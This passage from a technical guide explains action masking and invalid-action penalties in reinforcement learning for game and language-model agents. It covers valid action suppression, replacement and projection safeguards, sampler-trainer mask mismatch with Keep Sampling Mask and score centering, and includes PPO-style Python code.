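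Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem either, since agents trained with a penalty of 0 on the 24 × 24 map picked an invalid square about 198 times in a 200-step game. The penalty has to be large enough to affect behaviour but small enough not to outweigh the reward, and none of the four sizes tested worked on the larger maps.

The experiment used one simple task, one algorithm and only four seeds, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 40 and 1. The short training is a bigger limitation, because the penalised agents might have improved with many more steps. The masked agents had only a partial mask.

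### Agents that rarely act illegally

Language models usually start training with a much better grasp of the rules than a random game agent. *PGPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents on multi-step tasks, used an invalid-action penalty and counted illegal actions during training. The illegal-action rate was 0.33% in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and 1.69% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Over the last 30 training steps, the rates fell to 0.04% and 0.13% respectively.

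An illegal rate of 0.33% corresponds to an average legal mass of about 0.997. A mask would remove very little probability in ALFWorld, so it could help much less there than in microRTS. The rates don't show how much the penalty reduced illegal actions, because the models may have followed the rules from the start. *PGPO* also notes that the penalty mainly enforces format and executability, and doesn't help distinguish better legal actions from worse ones in a failed rollout.

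If nearly all of the shop agent's calls are already legal, these results favour a small penalty or a plain error message. But the developer should look at each tool separately, because a low overall rate of illegal calls can hide a problem with one action that is rarely legal but sometimes essential.

### Valid action suppression

Zabounidis and colleagues describe a problem they call valid action suppression, in which training an agent against an action in states where it is illegal can also make the agent less likely to take it in states where it is legal and necessary.

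Their example is a corridor with a staircase at the end. The agent must walk right to the staircase and then choose `descend`. In the corridor, `descend` does nothing, so the updates lower its logit and raise the logit of `right`. Because the network uses the same parameters at every position, lowering the logit of `descend` in the corridor also lowers it at the staircase, before the agent has ever been there.

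The proof needs two conditions:

1. In every state the agent visits, the illegal action is worse than the best legal action by some margin. The updates then push its logit down.
2. The network's internal description of the unvisited state overlaps with its descriptions of the visited ones, so that the push carries over.

To state the second condition exactly, let *φ(s)* be the list of numbers (features) with which the network describes state *s*, and let the logit of action *a* be *φ(s)* multiplied by a list of weights for that action, *wₐ*. Let *s\** be the unvisited state. The condition is:

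$$\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[c(s)\,\phi(s)\right]>0,\qquad c(s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,|A(s,a)|$$

The average is over the visited states, and *c(s)* is the strength of the push in state *s*. Each update lowers the logit at *s\** by the learning rate times the left-hand side, and *K* is the total reduction so far.

Softmax updates raise some logits by as much in total as they lower others. It follows that the denominator of the softmax at *s\** can't fall below its starting value. If all *n* actions start with equal probability, the probability of the suppressed action therefore satisfies:

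$$\pi(a\mid s^*)\le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

For example, suppose each position has two features, one for "floor" and one for "staircase", so a corridor square is (1, 0) and the staircase is (1, 1). Each update in the corridor lowers the "floor" weight of `descend` by 0.1. After 30 updates, the weights for `descend` are (−3, 0), so its logit at the staircase is also −3 (*K* = 3), although no update took place there. With 20 actions, the probability of `descend` at the staircase started at 1/20 and is now at most e⁻³/20 ≈ 0.0025, or about once in 400 visits.

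The bound is exponential in *K*, but not necessarily in training time. The push *c(s)* contains the action's current probability, so *K* grows more slowly as the action becomes rarer in the corridor.

A mask removes this push, but training in the corridor still raises the logit of `right` at the staircase through the shared features. If `right` is legal there too, it competes with `descend`. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) also points out that masked training punishes a bad legal action more than an illegal one, because the legal action loses probability while the illegal action's logit stays the same. This does no harm as long as the mask stays on.

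The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose `refund` is illegal until a search has found the order, and the agent seldom searches first early in training. Penalties for premature refunds would then also make `refund` less likely after a search, when the customer with the broken lamp should get $70.

### What entropy regularisation can repair

Entropy regularisation is a common way to keep an agent exploring. It adds a bonus to the training objective when the policy spreads its probability widely, and a weight *β* sets the size of the bonus. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a floor below which the bonus should keep the suppressed action from falling:

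$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta\,(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

Here *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward in one step, and *γ* is the discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards. Two of their agents used *β* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.99. With a maximum reward of 1, the floor is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. A floor of 0.001 would need a *β* of about 14, and a bonus that large would far outweigh the reward.

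The argument for the floor also has a gap, because it applies the bonus at *s\** itself, where an agent that hasn't reached the staircase gets no update. Until the agent gets there, the bonus can help only indirectly, by making `descend` less rare in the corridor and, through the shared features, somewhat less rare at *s\**. Once the agent reaches the staircase, the extra randomness from the bonus also makes it more likely to try `descend` there.

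The bonus doesn't depend on whether an action is legal. A larger *β* keeps the agent trying `descend` at the staircase, but it also makes the agent waste more steps on `descend` in the corridor. A mask avoids this trade-off because it can block `descend` in the corridor and allow it at the staircase.

### The tests in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues looked for suppression in two games, with four seeds per setting. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. Its `descend` action is legal only when the agent is on a ladder leading down and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. MiniHack Corridor-5 is a chain of five rooms with 11 actions, and its critical action is `open_door`.

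An illegal action in Craftax wastes a step but has no other effect and incurs no penalty, as with the penalty of 0 in microRTS. The Craftax result therefore doesn't compare masking with a penalty. By default, MiniHack applies a penalty of 0.01 for an illegal action that takes no game time.

Without a mask, the probability of `descend` in Craftax states where it was legal fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. In MiniHack, the probability of `open_door` fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both actions had probabilities of roughly 0.5 to 1 where they were legal.

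The final results differ much less than these probabilities do. In the table, the feedforward network has no memory of earlier steps, the recurrent network has such a memory, and the hybrid combines a transformer with another kind of sequence model.

| Network | Craftax: mask | Craftax: no mask | Craftax-Classic: mask | Craftax-Classic: no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 30.4 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
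| Recurrent | 38.3 | 36.7 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.6 | 43.9 | 18.9 | 19.2 |

In Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game with 17 actions on a single floor, the hybrid agent did slightly better without a mask. In MiniHack, both kinds of agent ended near the maximum return of 1, but the masked agents got there sooner. The recurrent agent needed 16% of training with a mask and 29% without, and the hybrid needed 63% and 84%, with a large spread between seeds.

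Suppression in these games therefore mostly delayed learning. An unmasked agent still occasionally reaches a ladder and tries `descend`, and once it has done so often enough, the action's probability recovers. Craftax training ran for a billion steps, so a delay of 100 million steps took up only a tenth of the run. A team limited to 50 million steps would have stopped training while the probability of `descend` was close to its lowest point.

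The proof has limits that matter for larger models. It treats the features as fixed, but real networks change them during training, and in Craftax `descend` recovered at the same time as the network began to represent ladder states differently. The researchers measured correlations of about 0.4 to 0.8 between the features of legal and illegal states, which supports the second condition but isn't the exact quantity in the theorem. The condition is also easy to meet, because many networks use ReLU units. Their outputs are never negative, so the left-hand side can't be negative either.

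The proof also doesn't directly cover a pretrained language model, because such a model doesn't start with equal probabilities. If the model hardly ever attempts an illegal call, *c(s)* is tiny and there is little suppression to spread. A developer can check for suppression by recording the probability of `refund` in states where a refund is correct. If that probability falls during training while the overall rate of illegal calls also falls, suppression is a likely cause.

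### Replacing or projecting the action

A program can also let the agent choose freely and change the choice before it takes effect. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares masking with two such methods for control systems where some actions are unsafe. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either drawn at random or supplied by a fixed fallback. Projection looks for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

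In the shop, replacement could swap the $700 refund for a reply that passes the customer to a supervisor. Projection would reduce the refund to $100, the most the agent may pay on its own, which is legal but too much for a $70 lamp. Projection also needs a measure of distance between actions, and there is no obvious one between `search` and `refund`.

The methods affect which safe actions the agent explores. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries the edge far more often than the middle. A fixed fallback makes the agent try that one action too often. Random replacement spreads the substitutes evenly over the safe actions. Masking preserves the policy's relative probabilities among the safe actions.

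Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), using five algorithm variants and ten seeds each. All three kept the system safe throughout, and replacement earned the highest average reward on the quadrotor. This ranking is weak evidence about tool calls, because most of the variants used continuous actions. For these the researchers had to devise their own form of masking, which works only when the safe range is a box centred on the full range. For a list of separate actions, they found masking effective and easy to implement.

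Replacement is more practical than masking when checking legality takes a lot of computation. Masking requires testing every action in every state, whereas replacement requires testing only the proposed action and having one fallback known to be safe. The shop's existing validation code is enough to test the proposed action.

When a program changes the agent's action, the algorithm has to learn from either the proposed $700 or the executed $100. In the quadrotor test, the best choice for both replacement and projection was to keep the proposed action and subtract a penalty from its reward. Agents trained this way earned more on average than agents with no safeguard. Learning from the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially in PPO, which is designed to learn from actions produced by its own recent policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook,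 says that the critic (the network that predicts future reward) should learn from the executed action. This advice fits best with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the executed action only with those algorithms. A mask over separate actions avoids the choice because the agent executes the action it samples.

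A penalty helped here after failing in microRTS, probably because the safeguard always executes a safe action, so the agent keeps collecting useful experience while it learns from the penalty to need fewer corrections.

Projection in particular needs the penalty because it gives different illegal proposals the same reward. If the agent proposes $150, $700 or $7,000, the program pays $100 each time and the reward is the same, so the agent can't learn from the reward that $150 was the smallest mistake. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in a newer analysis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In the first of the two designs they compare, the projection belongs to the environment and the critic has to learn its effect. In the second, the projection is the last layer of the policy, and the gradient passes through it. The optimal values are the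 same in both designs under mild assumptions, but aliasing does more damage in the second because parts of the gradient vanish. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which here is $50, $600 or $6,900. With suitable remedies, the second design matched or beat the first across a range of environments.

### When legality is unknown until the agent tries

Computing a mask sometimes takes too much computation to be practical. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of civil engineering, where checking whether one design change is permissible may take extensive simulation. Developers usually penalise illegal actions instead, which they consider fundamentally flawed for learning the rules. Whether an action is legal is fixed and can be learned from one attempt, but a penalty mixes this information with rewards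 that vary by chance, so the agent keeps repeating mistakes it could have ruled out.

One proposal is for the agent to store the result of every attempt and never repeat a known violation. The agent can also generalise to actions it hasn't tried. The proposal models an action as legal if a weighted sum of *d* known features is positive, and each attempt reveals the exact sum. An agent that avoids every action its past results rule out then makes at most *d* mistakes, however many actions there are.

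The order of the attempts also matters. In Reboul and colleagues' model, an illegal action ends the episode, so an early mistake can lose the reward of all *H* steps. An optimistic algorithm, which assumes that every untested action is legal and leads to the best outcome, keeps making such early mistakes. Reboul and colleagues construct a case where the agent can instead test the same actions at the last step of a detour, where a wrong choice still leaves a reward of *H* − 2. With *H* = 100, a failed test loses 100 points at the start and 2 at the end of the detour, so they design an algorithm that plans to test actions where failure loses little reward.

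A real tool usually returns only yes or no, so the limit of *d* mistakes doesn't apply to the shop. Storing known violations still works there, as long as the program deletes them when the facts change. For example, a refund that fails today because the supervisor hasn't approved it may be legal tomorrow.

### How a mask can harm exploration

A mask does harm when it blocks a useful action. This can happen because of a bug, or because the developer uses the mask to enforce advice. Suppose the developer blocks `search` whenever the customer has already given an order number, because looking up the order seems redundant. The same tool also looks up shop rules, so the agent can never discover that the shop replaces broken goods for free. With a small penalty on `search` instead, the agent could still have discovered this.

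Safety masks have the same problem when they are too cautious. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. Many safety masks depend on an estimate of risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that calculates the risk of every action in a grid world and passes the result to PPO as a yes/no mask. In one test, the ground next to lava is slippery, so a strict risk threshold could block the only short route, while a loose one lets the agent fall in more often. In another test, where an adversary hunts the agent, the paper reports a clear benefit from masking because the agent could concentrate on its task without first learning evasion by trial and error.

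A mask can also hide the consequences of errors. Krasowski and colleagues note that agents without a safeguard may learn more about the environment because they see what unsafe actions do. In the shop, a rejected $140 refund might return the message "supervisor approval required". A masked agent can't attempt the refund, so it never sees the message or practises asking for approval. Zabounidis and colleagues also found that masked agents' features hardly separate legal from illegal states, which is a problem if the mask is later removed.

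When errors do little harm, a developer can recover this information by turning off the mask in some rollouts on a copy of the database. This isn't an option with real payments, and a penalty alone is also a poor choice there because the agent learns from it only after the money has been sent.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suggested method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are known and most choices are illegal at the start | Mask | Random attempts would rarely find a reward. |
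| An essential action is legal only in rare states | Mask, and record the action's probability in those states | A penalty elsewhere can suppress it. |
| The model already acts legally almost all the time | Small penalty or error message | A mask would change little. |
| A program can check one action but can't list all legal ones | Replacement with a safe fallback, plus a small penalty | One check per step is enough. |
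| The action is a continuous quantity with a limit | Replacement, or projection with a penalty proportional to the correction | Without the penalty, small and large violations earn the same reward. |
| Nobody can compute legality in advance | Attempts where errors are cheap, with stored results | One failure can settle the question. |
| The rule is only advice about what works well | No mask | The agent may find a better way. |
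| A violation causes real harm | Mask or replacement, plus a check before execution | A penalty comes after the harm. |

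## Using the mask in the policy update

During training, the sampler uses the policy's probabilities to draw an action, and the trainer later recomputes the probability of that action to decide how to change the parameters. For language models, the sampler and trainer are usually separate programs, so a mask in the sampler doesn't automatically apply in the trainer. If the trainer omits the mask, it computes the update for a different policy from the one that chose the actions.

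### The gradient of the masked policy

Huang and Ontañón prove that the update is correct when both programs use the masked policy, π′. They prove the first step below and then apply the policy gradient theorem, a standard result that the other steps derive.

1. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so π′ has a gradient with respect to the parameters *θ*.
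2. The agent samples from π′. The probability *P(τ)* of a rollout *τ* is therefore the product of π′(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) over all steps, times the probabilities of the environment's responses. The mask comes from the rules, so *θ* affects only the π′ factors.
3. The expected reward *J* is the sum of *P(τ)R(τ)* over all rollouts, where *R(τ)* is the rollout's total reward. Because ∇*P* = *P* ∇log *P*, the gradient of *J* is the average of *R(τ)* ∇log *P(τ)* over sampled rollouts.
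4. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain *θ*, so their gradient is zero and only the policy's terms remain:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi'}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi'_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient of a log-probability is called the score. In every state, the score of π′ averages to zero over actions drawn from π′, because the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action therefore leaves the average update unchanged, so an advantage can replace the total reward.

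In the example with four equal logits, suppose the agent samples the search action and the advantage is +1. The softmax score for the chosen logit is one minus that action's probability, and the score for each other logit is the negative of its action's probability. Naive masking samples from the same masked policy but computes the score with the unmasked probabilities.

| | `search` | $70 refund | $700 refund (illegal) | Final reply |
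|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked gradient | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Naive gradient | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Naive minus masked | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.25 | 0.08 |

### What naive masking adds

For a legal action, π(*a* | *s*) = *Z(s)* π′(*a* | *s*), where *Z* is the legal mass. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi'_\theta(a\mid s)+\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta(s)$$

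The naive gradient is therefore the masked gradient plus the gradient of log *Z*. For each logit, the extra term equals the masked probability minus the unmasked one. In the example, this term is 1/3 − 1/4 ≈ 0.08 for each legal action and 0 − 1/4 = −0.25 for the illegal one, which matches the last row of the table.

The absolute values of the extra term add up to 2(1 − *Z*). This sum is 0.5 in the example, 1.96 when the legal mass is 0.02, and 0.006 when it is 0.997. Naive masking therefore makes little difference to a model that chooses legal actions almost all the time.

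The extra term is the same for every legal action. It raises the legal mass when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. For example, if `{"` is the only legal first token of a call, its masked probability is 1 whatever the parameters are, so the masked gradient is zero. Under naive masking, a failed rollout still makes the model less likely to write `{"`.

The term also changes the relative probabilities of the legal actions, because it raises each legal logit in proportion to that action's probability. If the only two legal actions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, *Z* is 0.8 and the term raises their logits by 0.15 and 0.05. The term therefore widens the gap between the two actions when the advantage is positive and narrows it when the advantage is negative.

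### Why GRPO doesn't cancel it

On average, the extra update in a state equals the mean advantage in that state times the gradient of log *Z*. If the baseline is exactly the masked policy's expected reward from that state onwards, the mean advantage is zero, so the extra term cancels over many samples, although it still adds noise. This cancellation requires rollouts from the current policy. A critic only estimates the baseline, so some of the term remains.

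GRPO uses one baseline for the whole rollout, as does RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), a similar method whose baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. Suppose the average reward on the lamp complaint is 0.5 overall, 0.8 when the agent's first search finds order 4417, and 0.2 when it looks up the wrong order. The tokens that follow then have an average advantage of +0.3 after the good search and −0.3 after the bad one. Naive masking therefore raises the legal mass after the good search and lowers it after the bad one, even if the model writes the next call equally well in both cases.

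Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem for any mismatch between sampler and trainer. They split the average update after a given text into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)$$

Here *q* is the sampler's distribution, *R* is the reward or advantage, and *s* is the score that the trainer computes. The covariance contains the information about which token led to which reward. The other part, which they call drift, depends only on the average reward and moves the trainer towards the sampler or away from it. For a mask, the average score under the sampler equals the gradient of log *Z*, so the extra term in naive masking is a case of drift.

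Rollout length can add a bias. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) show in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that advantages that sum to zero over rollouts may not sum to zero over tokens. Suppose a successful rollout has 100 tokens with an advantage of +0.5 each, and a failed one has 300 tokens with −0.5 each. The average advantage per token is (50 − 150) / 400 = −0.25. If failures tend to be longer, naive masking lowers the legal mass overall.

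The loss of legal probability can also accelerate. In the paper's simplest model, all permitted tokens share one logit and all other tokens share another. Under a constant advantage, the probability *x* on the other tokens changes at a rate proportional to *x*²(1 − *x*). The same equation holds for a legality mask when the legal and illegal actions form two such groups. The change is about 1,260 times as fast at *x* = 0.5 as at *x* = 0.01. A negative average advantage therefore raises the illegal probability slowly at first and then faster, while a positive one lowers it more and more slowly as it nears zero.

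### Naive masking in microRTS

Huang and Ontañón included naive masking in their harvesting experiment, again with four seeds per map.

| Map | Return: masked | Return: naive | Training needed to solve: masked | Training needed to solve: naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 59.61 | 8.67% | 11.74% |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 11.13% | 13.97% |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 11.47% | 30.59% |
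| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 38.50 | 18.38% | 49.14% |

Returns were comparable on the three larger maps. On the smallest map, the naive agents learned to cross to the other side and harvest extra resources. Both kinds of agent found their first reward equally early, as expected, because they used the same masked sampler. But the naive agents needed much more training on the large maps, and the KL divergence between their policies before and after an update was far higher than in any other condition.

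The algorithm was PPO with a critic, so its baseline varied by state and should have cancelled part of the extra term. This may be why the naive agents still learned the task. The high divergence may have two causes. An untrained agent on the largest map has a legal mass of about 0.003 when choosing a unit, and at that mass the extra term is close to its maximum size. The algorithm also made ten passes over each batch, and after the first pass the data no longer came exactly from the current policy. Huang and Ontañón didn't test these explanations separately. The result is weak evidence about GRPO, which lacks the per-state baseline.

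### When sampler and trainer use different probabilities

With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, PPO maximises:

$$\min\bigl(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\bigr),\qquad r=\frac{\text{probability in the trainer}}{\text{probability at sampling}}$$

The ratio *r* should equal 1 before the first update on a batch. Suppose the legal mass is 0.02 and only the sampler applies the mask. A legal action with a masked probability of 0.5 then has an unmasked probability of 0.01, so *r* starts at 0.02.

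With an advantage of +1, the two terms inside the minimum are 0.02 and 0.8. The first is smaller, so the gradient passes through, but the factor *r* makes it 50 times too small. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −0.02 and −0.8. The second is smaller and constant, so the gradient is zero, and the agent learns nothing from its failures in that state until the legal mass reaches about 0.8.

The reverse mismatch occurs when the trainer applies the mask but the stored probability was computed before masking. The ratio then starts at 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. With a positive advantage, the minimum is the constant 1.2, so the gradient is zero. With a negative advantage, the minimum is −50, so the update is 50 times too large.

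| Stored probability | Trainer | Starting ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Masked | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| Masked | Unmasked | 0.02 | 50 times too small | No update |
| Unmasked | Masked | 50 | No update | 50 times too large |
| Unmasked | Unmasked | 1 | Naive masking | Naive masking |

The case in the last row is the hardest to notice because the ratio looks correct. It can arise from default settings. According to Wang and colleagues, the inference engine vLLM by default returns log-probabilities from before top-p and top-k truncation, two common ways of discarding unlikely tokens. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the remedy for the sampler, which is to report the distribution from which it actually drew the token.

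A correct ratio doesn't solve the problem either if the trainer stays unmasked. The exact ratio of unmasked to masked probability is *Z* for every legal action, so it multiplies the drift by *Z* without changing its direction. Some algorithms multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a rollout, which can reverse the drift. Suppose one opening token leads to text where the mask keeps 0.51 of the probability, and another leads to text where it keeps 0.99. The product gives the second rollout almost twice the weight of the first, including at the opening token, where the mask removed nothing. Wang and colleagues construct a case with these numbers in which the policy's entropy rises instead of falling.

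### Keep Sampling Mask

Language-model developers encountered this mismatch when using truncated sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches *p*. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities, as a legality mask does.

According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), truncating during training improves the quality of the responses and keeps extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. But if the sampler truncates and the trainer doesn't, the two policies choose from different sets of tokens, which breaks the assumptions behind the ratio and destabilises training. The report's solution, Keep Sampling Mask, saves the permitted tokens at each position during sampling and applies the same set in the trainer. DeepSeek-AI found that combining it with top-p kept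 the model's language consistent during training, but published no measurements of the effect.

The same report describes a related loss mask that drops a failed rollout when the average log-ratio between sampler and trainer is too large. This filter also requires the sampler and trainer to apply the same legality mask. If only the sampler applied one, with *Z* = 0.02, the log-ratio at that token would be log 50 ≈ 3.9 even with unchanged parameters. With enough such tokens, the filter would discard failed tool calls solely because of the mismatch.

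The four-step proof applies directly to a legality mask computed from the shop's rules, because the mask doesn't depend on the model's parameters. With top-p, the set of permitted tokens depends on the model's own probabilities, so a small parameter change can add or remove a token and change the policy discontinuously. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) handles this by recording the set for every token and computing the gradient with that set held fixed.

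### What applying the mask in training achieves

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on mathematics problems by comparing an ordinary trainer with one that rescales its probabilities over the permitted tokens. In most runs, the sampler used top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. A 9-billion-parameter model started at 78.7% accuracy on held-out problems and trained for ten steps.

| Sampler | Trainer | Accuracy after ten steps |
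|---|---|---|
| Truncated | No correction | 75.3% |
| Truncated | Applies the truncation | 84.2% |
| Not truncated | No correction needed | 84.0% |

The correction added 8.8 points before rounding, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 15.1 over four seeds. But the starting model had already trained for 20 steps without the correction, so some of the gain may be recovery from damage done during those steps.

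Longer runs with a 2-billion-parameter model produced a larger gap. Without the correction, and with over-length responses counted as failures, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50. With the correction, it reached 69.2% after 100 steps. The sampler removed only about 1% of the probability on average, which suggests that a small mismatch can severely reduce accuracy when it affects every token over many steps.

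The researchers also tested whether the ratio could correct the drift, which they measured by comparing two treatments of over-length responses. Leaving these responses out of the loss lowered the policy's entropy and counting them as failures raised it, but only under truncated sampling. Exact per-token ratios left 98% of this difference in place. Making four clipped updates per batch increased the difference sevenfold, while applying the truncation in the trainer removed nearly all of it. A second model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, moved in the same directions but only about an eighth as far.

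These results transfer only partly to legality masks. The paper's rule for whether drift raises or lowers the policy's entropy depends on truncation always keeping the most probable tokens, but a legality mask can forbid even the most probable one. A legality mask can also remove far more probability than top-p, which never removes more than 5% at *p* = 0.95.

Wang and colleagues list Microsoft, Xiaomi and Cognition, besides DeepSeek, as developers of recent systems that reapply the sampling mask in training. Their survey of training frameworks, from October 2026, found very different defaults:

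| Handling of truncation | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Reapplies the stored mask automatically | TRL's asynchronous GRPO trainer, prime-rl, slime (for top-p only) |
| Can reapply it, but off by default | SkyRL |
| Recomputes the permitted set in the trainer | NeMo-RL (automatic), Unsloth (off by default) |
| Subtracts the average score, off by default | verl |
| Refuses top-p below 1 | torchtitan |
| No correction | OpenRLHF, TRL's standard GRPO trainer, ROLL, AReaL and others |

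Most of the frameworks without a correction don't truncate by default, so they cause no mismatch until a user changes the settings, but ROLL does truncate by default. A framework that supports top-p may not support a grammar's mask, so a developer should test the mask separately.

### Subtracting the average score

Marek and Ryabinin propose another correction, score centering. The trainer keeps its unmasked probabilities but subtracts the average score under the sampler from every score. In the four-action example, the naive gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and the average score is (0.08, 0.08, −0.25, 0.08). Subtracting the average from the naive gradient gives the masked gradient exactly. Wang and colleagues prove that the two corrections agree for any truncation, and the proof also works for a legality mask.

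Score centering is useful when the sampler and trainer also differ for other reasons, such as lower numerical precision in the sampler. It is difficult to compute exactly because it requires an average over the whole vocabulary. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 highest probabilities and approximate the rest with the trainer's distribution. This approximation matched the full calculation in every setting they tested. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) objects to it because it is biased. Estimating the average from extra tokens drawn from the sampler's distribution gave a higher final score in every comparison in that paper.

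When the model is generating a tool name or an order number, usually fewer than 128 tokens are legal, so the stored list covers all of them and the shortcut is exact. In free text, thousands of tokens are legal, and the shortcut would give some of the remaining probability to illegal tokens.

### Storing masks

A mask over a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens takes one bit per token, or about 19 kilobytes at each position. An 8,000-token rollout would need about 150 megabytes. There are cheaper options:

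- If few tokens are legal, store their identifiers. Twenty identifiers of four bytes each take 80 bytes.
- If many positions share a mask, store one copy and a reference at each position. Most positions in free text can share one.
- If the mask comes from a fixed grammar, store the grammar's version and rebuild the mask from the text.

Rebuilding the mask is risky when it depends on live data. If a supervisor approves the $140 refund between sampling and training, the rebuilt mask permits an amount that the agent couldn't choose, and the trainer would then lower that amount's logit. The shop should store either the mask or a snapshot of the order data.

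Recomputing a top-p mask can also exclude the token that the agent drew, because the two engines round numbers differently. Wang and colleagues saw this at about 0.06% of tokens and added the drawn token back to the allowed set, since its log-probability would otherwise be minus infinity.

### Entropy over the legal actions

An entropy bonus should use π′ too. Unmasked entropy is highest when all choices, legal or not, are equally likely. If three of 1,000 choices are legal, the legal choices then have a total probability of only 0.003. A bonus on the unmasked policy therefore keeps pushing probability towards illegal choices, though the effect doesn't show until the mask is removed.

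Unmasked entropy is also a misleading measure of exploration. For the policy that gives the illegal $700 refund a probability of 0.97 and the three legal actions 0.01 each, the unmasked entropy is about 0.17, which makes the policy look almost deterministic. With the mask, the entropy is log 3 ≈ 1.10, the highest possible value for three actions.

A masked policy's maximum entropy depends on the number of legal actions, so average entropy can fall simply because the agent reaches states with fewer legal actions. Dividing entropy by the logarithm of that number makes it comparable across states, except where only one action is legal and the entropy is always zero.

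Forced tokens add nothing to the masked gradient, but many losses divide by the total number of tokens, including forced ones. If 12 of the 15 tokens in a refund call are forced, each of the three free tokens gets a fifth of the weight it would have in an average over free tokens alone. Fixed JSON syntax can so weaken the training signal for the refund amount.

### Numerical traps

The constant that replaces an illegal logit can cause errors. The value −100,000,000 works in 32-bit arithmetic but is outside the range of the 16-bit format fp16 (about ±65,500), where it can become minus infinity. Minus infinity works in a softmax, but the entropy formula then multiplies it by zero. The result is "not a number", which can spread to every parameter. A constant such as −10 is also unsafe, because a legal logit can be lower than that.

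An empty mask, which marks every action as illegal, is more dangerous with a finite constant than with minus infinity. If every logit becomes the same large negative number, softmax gives all the illegal actions equal probability, and the agent samples one without an error message. The code should check that at least one action is legal before it samples.

The trainer must also divide the logits by the sampler's temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. When several filters apply to the same token, the final set of permitted tokens should be stored, because top-p can keep different tokens depending on whether it runs before or after a grammar mask.

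The code below selects the legal logits instead of overwriting the illegal ones, so it doesn't need the constant. It handles one decision at a time.

```python
# Sampler
legal = build_mask(state)               # True for each legal choice
assert legal.any()
z = old_policy(state).float() / temperature
old_logp = z - logsumexp(z[legal])      # valid only for legal choices
action = draw(choices[legal], probabilities=exp(old_logp[legal]))
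save(state, action, legal, old_logp[action])

# Trainer (saved_logp is the value saved above)
assert legal[action]
z = policy(state).float() / temperature
log_Z = logsumexp(z[legal]) - logsumexp(z)
logp = z - logsumexp(z[legal])
ratio = exp(logp[action] - saved_logp)
gain = min(ratio * advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * advantage)
entropy = -(exp(logp[legal]) * logp[legal]).sum()
loss = -gain - beta * entropy           # beta: weight of the entropy bonus
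record(log_Z, ratio, entropy, legal.sum())
```

The trainer records log *Z* but leaves it out of the loss. If the loss also contains a KL penalty, the trainer needs to mask the reference model's probabilities in the same way as the policy's.

### Tests and signals to log

Three tests before training catch most mistakes. First, while the parameters are unchanged, every ratio should be 1, apart from rounding. Second, the gradient on every illegal logit should be zero. This test also detects naive masking, which the first test misses. Third, with every advantage set to +1, the updates should average roughly zero over many samples, because a constant reward doesn't favor any action.

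During training, an average of the log-ratios can hide large changes. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ratios of 10 and 0.1, which cancel to a geometric mean of 1. In one real response of 8,619 tokens, the mean absolute log-ratio was almost ten times the size of the signed mean. An average can also hide a large divergence at a single token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues) derives error bounds that depend on the largest divergence at any one token, so the maximum is worth recording too.

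| Signal | Healthy value | Likely cause of a problem |
|---|---|---|
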